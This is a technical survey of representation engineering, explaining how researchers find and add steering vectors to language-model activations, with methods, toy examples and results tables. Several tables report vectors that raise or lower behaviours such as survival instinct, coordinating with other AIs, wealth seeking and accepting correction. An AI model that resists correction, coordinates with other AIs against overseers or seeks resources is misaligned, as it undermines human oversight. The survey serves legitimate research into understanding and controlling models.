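# Representation Engineering: Linear, Affine and Low-Rank Interventions on Model Activations

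## What it means to edit a model's activations

Representation engineering is a family of methods that change what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. People usually change such a model's behaviour by rewriting the text it receives (prompting) or by training it further (fine-tuning), which alters its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Representation engineering leaves the prompt unchanged and, in its simplest form, the weights too. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, define it as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. A concept is any property that a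 person can name and that the edit aims to change, such as sentiment, truthfulness, a topic or a personality trait.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In "On Monday, she missed her train", the word "Monday" is typically one token. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length, d, is called the model's width. Much of the early work on editing activations used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its smallest version has a width of 768, and its largest, GPT-2 XL, has a width of 1,600.

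The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "missed" can pick up something from the vector at "Monday". It runs as several heads in parallel: each head maps the vector down into a smaller space, combines it there with material from other positions, and maps the result back up to full width. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

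new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

This running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

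An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Training determines what its entries represent, and a single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a change at one layer remains in the input to every later layer unless a later update cancels it.

### Where an edit goes, and its two steps

An intervention is a function f that replaces an activation h with f(h) while the model runs, and all downstream computation uses f(h). Its designer must choose the layer, the component (such as the residual stream or the output of one attention head) and the token positions.

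The choice of layer can determine whether an edit works. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for vectors that would make the smallest GPT-2 produce a given sentence. They scored the match with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100. Adding the vector at layer 6 scored 100, adding it to the initial token vectors scored 34, and adding it right before the final prediction scored less than 7. Editing only the first position at layer 6 still scored 99.8, so the number of positions mattered much less than the layer.

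Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited activations inside attention heads. They trained a small classifier on each head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance and the best reached 83.3% accuracy, so they edited only the top-scoring heads. They applied the edit at every newly generated token, whereas Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, added theirs at only some positions.

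These edits require knowing what to change h towards, so researchers first find how the model represents a concept, then use that knowledge to change the representation on new inputs. To make a model more honest, for example, a researcher might run it on prompts that tell it to be honest and on prompts that tell it to lie, subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first, and add the resulting vector whenever the model answers a question. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call these steps reading and control, and warn that a method that does well at reading may fail at control. Some methods don't separate the two steps. Subramani and his co-authors search directly for a vector that produces the output they want, without asking what it represents.

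### Origins

Researchers did arithmetic on internal vectors before the transformer existed. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that word embeddings, which give each word one vector, contain regular offsets. King minus queen roughly equals man minus woman, so adding a single "male to female" vector to king gives a vector close to queen. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby et al., 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). By 2016, researchers could also make a generated face smile by shifting the image generator's internal vector along a "smile" direction.

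Work on language models came later. An early example, the Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues (2020), used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards a wanted attribute. Subramani and colleagues kept the model frozen, found one vector per sentence by gradient descent (many small adjustments, each raising a score), and called the results steering vectors. In 2023 three groups made the idea general. Li and colleagues found that, on a test of common misconceptions, a classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. The activations held information that did not reach the output, so they shifted the activations towards "true". Turner and colleagues avoided the search for a vector by running the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracting one activation from the other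 and adding the difference. They named the approach activation engineering. Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering". They took from neuroscience the view that researchers should study activity across whole populations of neurons more than single neurons and their wiring, and applied it to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and many other topics.

### The linear representation hypothesis

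It is not obvious why adding one vector to hundreds or thousands of numbers should change one property of the text and leave the grammar intact. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis: models encode concepts as directions in activation space, and position along a direction gives the intensity of the concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a bare formal version, in which h is a sum with one vector per concept present:

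h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If that is right, adding more of c₁ strengthens the first concept and leaves the other terms where they were.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak version. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can say that any counterexample was never one of the "some". They want each claim to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best example is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece. With the same network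 and boards, accuracy rose to 99% when the pieces were described as "mine" or "yours" instead.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that a linear classifier can detect a concept from h, and the second is that the rest of the network uses the information the classifier detects. Editing depends on the second claim, which Park and co-authors built into their definition for two-valued concepts. Under that definition, restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), a direction represents a concept only if moving along it makes the concept more probable in the output. Their theory covers only the last layer, but experiments mostly find that steering is strongest in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch.

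Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a displacement v, which is added to an activation h, and a classifier's weights w, whose dot product with h gives a score, are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If we change coordinates so that every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then v becomes Av but w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore need not be the best one to add to produce it.

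### Days of the week

The best-known exception to the hypothesis is the way some models represent days and months in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

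No single steering vector can advance every day of the week when the days are arranged in a circle. On an ideal circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, so a vector that moves one day forward moves another backward. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn moves every day forward by one. The circle refutes the claim that every concept is one-dimensional, but Engels and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both count it as compatible with linearity in a broader sense because it lies in a two-dimensional plane.

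Engels and colleagues also suspected that the circle was continuous, with the arc between Monday and Tuesday representing the times in between, because phrases like "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found evidence against this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equal push along a "late–early" direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When prompts hedged between two days, activations mostly moved towards the centre along one day's spoke and left the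 arc between the days empty. The weekday circle therefore looks like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Weekdays have only seven values, though, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Kinds of map

The most basic difference between interventions is the form of f. In the table, W is a d × d matrix, b and v are vectors, and α, the steering strength, is a number that scales the edit.

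| Kind of map | f(h) | Numbers to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | h + αv | d |
| Linear | Wh | d² |
| Affine | Wh + b | d² + d |
| Low-rank | h + BAh + b, with A of size r × d and B of size d × r | 2rd + d |
| Non-linear | anything that cannot take the form Wh + b | no fixed number |

These kinds of edit overlap. Every linear map is affine (with b = 0), and so is every translation (with W = I, the identity matrix). A low-rank edit is an affine map in which the part of the change that depends on h passes through only r dimensions, where r is far smaller than d. With d = 768 and r = 4, it has 6,912 parameters, compared with 590,592 for an unrestricted affine map. Removing the component of h along a direction v, which gives h − (vᵀh/‖v‖²)v, is linear and has r = 1.

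In the literature, "linear steering" usually means adding a vector to an activation, which is a translation rather than a linear map. A linear map leaves the zero vector where it is, whereas h + αv sends zero to αv. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) defines affine maps exactly but then calls a shift by the difference of two means "a linear translation". Zou and colleagues list h ± v under "Linear Combination", which correctly describes how the two vectors are combined but not the map from h to h ± v. This usage does some harm because the two kinds of map have different effects. A translation moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves all the differences between them. A linear map can change those differences by stretching, flattening or rotating the cloud of activations, but if the cloud's average is zero, it stays at zero.

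Non-linear edits can be simple. Zou and colleagues add v when its dot product with h is positive and subtract it when the dot product is negative. Singh and colleagues apply Wh + b to activations from text that shows the unwanted concept and leave the others unchanged. This rule as a whole isn't affine, even though both of its branches are.

These names describe the edit but give little indication of its effect, because the later layers are non-linear. For example, Subramani and colleagues pushed the sentence "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1 the model returned the sentence unchanged, but at 1.5 it described the desserts as "very tasty".

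### A toy example

The maps are easier to compare in an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose each activation has only two entries, making it a point in the plane, and that activations fall into two equally common classes. The source class might come from toxic text and the target class from harmless text. An edit should move source activations towards the target class.

| Class | Mean | Covariance |
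| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | (0, 1) | diag(1, 4) |
| Target | (2, 1) | diag(4, 1) |

The covariance matrix describes how a class spreads around its mean. Here diag(1, 4) means a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, with no correlation. The source class is a tall, narrow cloud, and the target class is a low, wide one centred two units to its right. The activation to edit, h = (0.5, 3), belongs to the source class and lies half a unit to the right of the source mean and two units above it.

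## Finding the direction or subspace of a concept

In the toy example, the table of means gives the direction from one class to the other. No such table exists for a real model, so a researcher must estimate the direction from a sample of activations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and also reflect the prompt's topic, grammar and format. Wehner and colleagues sort the estimation methods into three groups.

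| Route | Inputs | Computation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading activations | Texts with and without the concept, often in pairs | Record activations on both sets and compare them | One vector per layer |
| Optimising for outputs | Questions with a wanted and an unwanted answer | Adjust a vector by gradient descent until the wanted answers become likelier | One vector, at a chosen layer |
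| Learning features without labels | A large body of general text | Train a sparse autoencoder, then search its features | Thousands of directions, from which the researcher picks |

### Building the contrast

The first route needs two sets of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. One way to produce them is with a pair of opposed instructions, as in the earlier honesty example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model write answers under two system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), one aligned and one malicious, and takes the activations from those answers.

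Another common template is the two-option question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it for behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. Only this last token differs, so subtracting one text's activations at that token from the other's should cancel most of what the texts share.

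Researchers can also build the contrast from a model's mistakes. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, ran a model on a labelled dataset and collected the questions it got wrong. If the model answered "London" when asked for the capital of France, the positive text was the question followed by "Paris" and the negative text was the question followed by "London". They also tried contrasting whole questions the model got right with ones it got wrong. The two versions based on the model's chosen answers beat this method on 13 of 15 tasks about bias, morality and alignment. This is unsurprising because questions the model gets right differ from those it gets wrong in much besides correctness. The vectors gave little consistent benefit on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

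When texts don't come in natural pairs, researchers can match them afterwards. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative one in the same batch and takes the difference. This matching can change the average difference because it can reuse some negative activations and skip others. If each activation were used exactly once, the mean of the differences would equal the difference of the means, however the texts were paired. Matching also matters for some methods because they use the individual differences.

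A vector built from two-option questions may capture the answer's letter more than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector represented the meaning, it should have shifted the model towards whichever letter now stood for the target label. Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly kept shifting it towards the old letter. With the original lettering, they widened the score gap between the target and source labels by 4.63. After the letters changed, the gap between the old letters still widened by 3.00 to 4.13, while the gap between the letters that now stood for those labels changed by −0.97 to 2.18. However, on Social Chemistry 101, another set of moral judgements,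 the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

Wehner and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the options, so that the effects of the letters should cancel when averaged. They cite Wang and Shu (2023), who found that two-option prompts worked better than free-form answers, perhaps because the letter concentrates the relevant information in one token. The experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that some such gains may arise because the direction encodes the letter as well as the concept, at least where the test uses the same lettering as the training texts.

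### Which activation to read

A text of fifty tokens offers fifty activations at every layer. Researchers usually take the last one or average them all, and until recently there was little evidence to favour either. In July 2026, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested the choice directly. They built vectors for 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing to answer and talking nonsense, with 16 source prompts for each. The edit was always the addition of a vector during generation. An output counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. These are the average success rates over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

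| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Text that visibly contains the behaviour is a poor source by itself. The best source was the last token of the prompt, which Ye and colleagues call an execution boundary because the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. In the table, averaging helps when the text includes both the prompt and the answer but hurts when the text stops at the prompt, which may explain why earlier work disagreed about averaging.

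Answering in an angry style is an awkward test case because the model is still preparing to write more angry text halfway through the answer. They therefore turned to tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, which the model has finished once it writes the answer. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. In another test, they took vectors built on prompts with answers and removed the direction found at the execution boundary. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors had worked partly through the same direction.

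An activation at the boundary also reflects the question and the half-finished sentence. For a prompt that targets coffee and ends "Mornings feel easier when I have my", the researchers ran that ending without the earlier instruction and examples and subtracted its activation. They call this tail subtraction. Using it instead of subtracting ordinary negative examples raised the success of averaged vectors from 0.60 to 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B, from 0.58 to 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.35 to 0.55 on Llama-3.1-8B.

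The evidence against using answer-only text is stronger than the evidence for using the last prompt token. On Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than reading the last prompt token (0.527 against 0.506). On Gemma, the two scored about the same for methods that subtract negative examples. The success rates are also inflated because they are the best found in a search over layers and strengths, but the last prompt token still beat answer-only text when the researchers chose those settings on separate questions.

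### From two sets of activations to one vector

Suppose a researcher has n pairs, with activations h⁺ᵢ for the texts that show the concept and h⁻ᵢ for those that do not, and write δᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ. Difference-in-means is the average of the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

For unpaired sets of activations of unequal size, the difference-in-means vector is the mean of one set minus the mean of the other. Its natural length is the distance between the two means.

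A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that h shows the concept:

P(concept | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The researcher then discards b and uses w, usually rescaled to length 1, as the steering direction.

The third method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences vary most. With δ̄ for their average,

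v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (uᵀ(δᵢ − δ̄))²

Since u and −u score the same, this gives an axis but does not determine which end corresponds to the concept. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both sets of activations onto v and flips v's sign if the positive set has the lower average projection.

### Why the vectors can disagree

In the toy example, difference-in-means gives (2, 0). A probe gives the same direction because both clouds are symmetric about the horizontal line through their means, so the second coordinate doesn't help a linear classifier. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for this match for one standard classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant. The discriminant's direction is S⁻¹v, where v is the difference in means and S is the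 spread within the classes, so it matches v when that spread is equal in all directions.

Now suppose that within each class both coordinates have variance 2 and covariance 1. The class means are unchanged, so difference-in-means is still (2, 0), but S⁻¹v is now (4/3, −2/3). Some of the noise in the first coordinate also appears in the second, and subtracting half the second coordinate removes part of it. S⁻¹v therefore classifies better than difference-in-means, but it is a worse edit because adding it also lowers the second coordinate, where the class means are equal. This illustrates the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between displacements and classifier weights.

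We can't use the length of w to decide how far to move an activation. If we multiplied every activation by ten, the difference in means would be ten times as large, but the w that gives the same predictions would be a tenth as long. When there are more dimensions than examples, some w can almost always separate the classes perfectly, and training can then keep improving its score just by making w longer, so the final length depends on when training stops. One common fix is to set the length to the standard deviation of the activations along w. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that this can produce a vector that points the right way but is much too short. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* instead multiplies the unit direction by the distance between the class means along it, so a strength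 of 1 moves an activation by that distance.

Probes and difference-in-means are nevertheless closely related. If training starts from w = 0 and b = 0 with equal numbers of examples in each class, the classifier initially gives every example a probability of one half. The first step of plain gradient descent then moves w exactly along the difference in means, but later steps change its direction.

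PCA can fail more badly, because the direction of greatest variance need not separate the classes at all. Suppose that topic, which is unrelated to the concept, gives both toy classes a vertical variance of 25. If the two members of each pair have unrelated topics, their differences have a variance of 50 vertically and only 5 horizontally. The first principal component is then (0, 1), at right angles to the difference in means. If the members share a topic, subtraction cancels the variance due to topic. But if every pair differs by exactly (2, 0), the differences do not vary, and Im and Li note that no first component exists.

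*EasySteer* offers a variant that fixes that last case by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its members, leaving δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2. These average to zero, so centring removes nothing, and the first principal component maximises the average of (uᵀδᵢ)², which is the variance of the differences plus the square of their mean along u. With perfect pairs it points along (1, 0), as it should. Two papers that both report using "PCA" may therefore have used methods that find very different directions.

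None of the three methods finds every difference between classes. The classes in the original toy example also differ in spread, which difference-in-means ignores. Pham and colleagues argue that real activations contain such differences too. One vector may also not be enough to represent a concept with several aspects. Wehner and colleagues describe methods that train several probes at right angles to one another, or that sort the differences into clusters and fit a probe to each. Keeping several principal components instead of one also gives a subspace.

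### How the reading methods compare

Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of turning two sets of activations into a direction, and difference-in-means did best in six. Probe weights came next, and PCA tended to do worse.

Im and Li ran the most controlled of these comparisons. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, edited the residual stream at layer 13 for every method, and chose each vector's strength using separate validation questions. The first three columns of numbers below give the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last two give the change, in percentage points, on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer.

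| Behaviour | Difference-in-means | Probe | PCA of differences | Already positive: difference-in-means | Already positive: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9 | 41.7 | 46.7 | −9.1 | +8.8 |
| Accepting correction | 85.7 | 79.5 | 64.3 | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 65.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 | −6.6 | +12.4 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 79.2 | 64.5 | −33.5 | +2.6 |
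| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 40.3 | 36.2 | −20.8 | +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 43.1 | 54.5 | −53.3 | +7.4 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 55.8 | 53.7 | −24.0 | +9.8 |

Difference-in-means performed best on all seven behaviours, and did so again when the researchers subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviour. But it did serious damage where the model was already behaving correctly. The vector is the shift from the negative class mean to the positive one, so adding it to an activation that is already positive pushes that activation well past the positive mean. If most cases are likely to be positive, the probe vector might work better, as might an edit that first checks whether h needs changing.

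The results on free-form answers were closer. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10, and a vector's effect was the difference in rating between adding and subtracting it. Difference-in-means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the probe on three. The probe's average effect over all seven was larger, at 1.65 points against 1.09, mainly because of one large result on accepting correction.

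Vector length may also partly explain the result of the multiple-choice comparison. The PCA vectors had length 1 and the largest strength tested was 3, so they could never move an activation by more than three units. Length can't fully explain the result, because for accepting correction the classes differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. But when Ye and colleagues searched strengths suited to each method and model, PCA of the differences did better than difference-in-means. On Gemma-2-9B, with activations from the last prompt token, PCA succeeded 83% of the time and difference-in-means 77%. This is odd in theory, because they centred the differences before applying PCA, which removes the mean. Possibly some prompts evoke the target more strongly than others, so the differences vary mostly along the concept's direction.

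Difference-in-means remains a sensible default, particularly when examples are scarce. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that the method kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, although vectors trained on outputs generally balanced effect and side effects better.

### Optimising a vector for its outputs

Activations on text that shows a behaviour do not always help to produce that behaviour, though reading methods assume they do. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat whether to claim some buried gold in secret or tell the authorities. They appended the answer letter for claiming it and added a "wealth-seeking" vector, obtained by averaging activation differences at such letters. The model still went on to recommend honesty.

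Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector directly on what the model writes. Each training example has a question q without options, a full response r₊ that shows the behaviour and a full response r₋ that shows the opposite. The vector v starts at zero. At each step the algorithm draws a sign s, either +1 or −1, and adds sv to the activations at one layer. For each response r it computes how much this changed the response's probability:

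R(r) = log [ P(r | q, with sv added) / P(r | q) ]

The loss for one example is

−log σ( sβ [ R(r₊) − R(r₋) ] )

and gradient descent adjusts v to lower its average. When s = +1, the loss falls if adding v makes r₊ likelier relative to r₋. When s = −1, it falls if subtracting v does the reverse. The constant β controls how far the steered model departs from the original. With v = 0 the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and adding v doubles the probability of r₊ and halves that of r₋, the loss falls to about 0.626.

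At the start of training, both signs push v the same way, towards the change in the activation that most increases log P(r₊) − log P(r₋). They begin to conflict only once v is large enough for the later layers to respond differently to +v and −v. Training with both signs therefore acts as a constraint that favours a vector able to turn the behaviour both up and down. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model's weights on preferred and rejected answers. BiPO instead trains only the d entries of v, which set both its length and its direction.

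*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO with β = 0.1 to train 32 vectors across the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models, making them seek or avoid a relationship with the user. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) predicts that BiPO will fail at drastic changes, such as making a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, because its loss compares the steered model with the original and so rewards staying close to it. It also cites evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models.

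Papers that propose an optimisation method usually report that it beats reading methods, but this is weak evidence because the researchers have a stake in the result. Wehner and colleagues found only two comparisons by researchers with no such stake. In one, reading methods were better at steering sentiment, and in the other, optimisation methods were better at steering towards concrete topics.

### Choosing from a learned dictionary

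The third route doesn't start from a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and z has far more entries than h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, which forces most of them to zero. Column j of W_d, written fⱼ, is the direction that feature j contributes to the activation. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. That is workable if only a few concepts are present at any one time, and the SAE tries to recover the separate directions.

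Training needs no labels but much more text than the other routes, and someone then has to find the right feature. People usually look at the texts on which each feature is most active, often using another language model to write the descriptions. With labelled examples, one can pick the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Yang and colleagues tested a version that scores each feature by AUROC, the chance that it is more active on a random text with the concept than on a random text without it. But steering with a feature that detects a concept may not produce that concept. Wehner and colleagues cite a case study by Durmus and colleagues (2024) in which the contexts that activated a feature did not always predict the effect of steering with it. Ye and colleagues took the features that were active across a whole batch of source prompts, tried each as a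 steering vector and kept the best, so they did not rely on detection alone.

How one applies the feature also matters, because an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. Let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error. The direct way to use feature j is to encode h, raise zⱼ by α, decode, and put the result back into the model:

f(h) = ĥ + αfⱼ = h − e + αfⱼ

Even with α = 0, the model runs on h − e, where e is the SAE's reconstruction error, so it loses everything the SAE failed to capture. Wehner and colleagues report that this method reduces capability more and takes more computation than ordinary steering. Steering with SAE features doesn't require encoding and decoding h, although they describe it as a requirement. Ye and colleagues add αfⱼ directly to h. Since the decoder is affine, this makes exactly the same change but keeps e, so SAE steering becomes an ordinary translation by a vector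 from a dictionary.

Some researchers have tried to clean up steering vectors by splitting them into SAE features and dropping the irrelevant ones. This is difficult because SAEs are trained on activations, while a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. The vector may therefore contain a negative amount of some feature, which an SAE can't represent because its ReLU only outputs values of zero or more.

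An SAE may also have no feature for the desired concept, such as honesty. Some models have no suitable public SAE at all. Ye and colleagues found none for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they left that model out of the SAE part of their study. On Gemma-2-9B, with activations from the last prompt token, the SAE features succeeded 70% of the time, slightly less often than difference-in-means. In earlier comparisons, SAE features did better in some cases and difference-in-means did better in others.

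## Adding a fixed vector

The simplest edit is the translation

f(h) = h + αv

In the toy example, v = (2, 0), so with α = 1 the edit moves h = (0.5, 3) to (2.5, 3). The source mean moves to the target mean, (2, 1), but the cloud stays tall and narrow, with a vertical variance of 4 compared with the target class's 1. So h starts one standard deviation above its class mean vertically and ends up two standard deviations above the target's.

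Adding the vector moves an activation already at the target mean past it, to (4, 1). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this overshoot as one of the method's major limitations.

### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens. They subtracted one prompt's residual stream activations from the other's at the input to one layer, which gave one difference vector per token position. They multiplied these vectors by a strength and added them to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at its first token. Attention then carried the change to later positions.

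Their running example was a "weddings" vector for GPT-2 XL, with a blank prompt as the contrast. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the edit. Changing sentiment degraded the output more. Llama-3-8B continued negative film reviews in a positive tone 67% of the time with the edit and 42% without, but the perplexity of its text (a rough measure of disfluency, based on how improbable the text is under another model) rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

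The difference between two prompts' activations reflects every way the prompts differ, including accidents of wording. Turner and colleagues tried pairs until they found ones that worked. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) objected that this method failed on some behaviours and prompts, and they used hundreds of pairs instead of one.

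### Contrastive activation addition

Their vector is the difference-in-means of activations at the answer letter in two-option questions. They add it to the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt. They tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each of seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

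| Behaviour | Subtracting v | No edit | Adding v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring a smaller reward sooner | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

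Adding the vector strengthened every behaviour except sycophancy. The edits did little harm to general knowledge. On a sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without an edit and between 0.57 and 0.65 with one. These results are for strengths of 1 and −1. GPT-4 and human readers both judged the written answers to be worse at larger strengths, so the researchers limited the range of strengths they used.

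Later work kept the formula but changed the training text and the tests. Gao and colleagues' finding that a vector can track the answer letter applies directly to this method. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also builds vectors from full written answers.

### Inference-time intervention

For each attention head they selected, with output x, Li and colleagues computed

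x + ασθ

where θ is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ. They edited 48 heads, with α set to 15.

The probes in this method mainly serve to pick the heads, although people often describe it as steering along probe directions. Li and colleagues compared several directions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Their score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model could not score well by always answering "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 without an edit, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with probe directions and 42.3 with the difference in means, which they used in most other experiments. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the edit raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1. Editing all the heads in LLaMA-7B, instead of only the selected ones, reached only 35.4.

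Probe accuracy is an unreliable way to choose heads. In one task in *RealControlBench* (2026), 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, so the code's tie-breaking determined which 48 were chosen, and the edited model got 0.0% of the task right. The probes had probably found a cue that is present in many heads but does not control the output. Even a well-chosen head may be too coarse a target. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B-chat on yes-or-no questions. It scored 70.5% without an edit, 71.6% with inference-time intervention on one head, and 74.5% when they changed only one of that head's 128 numbers. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so the result overstates the benefit. But changing other numbers in the same head made the model worse, so editing the whole head combines helpful and harmful changes.

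### Layer and token position

Steering is usually strongest in the middle layers, although the weddings vector was most effective at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects at layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models for the same seven behaviours. Each model had a narrow band of layers that worked best, but one model's band is a poor guide to another's. The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

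Such scans usually do not separate the effect of depth from the effect of strength. Activation norms grow roughly exponentially with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a relatively large push in early layers and a small one in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer, since they used the same strength at every layer.

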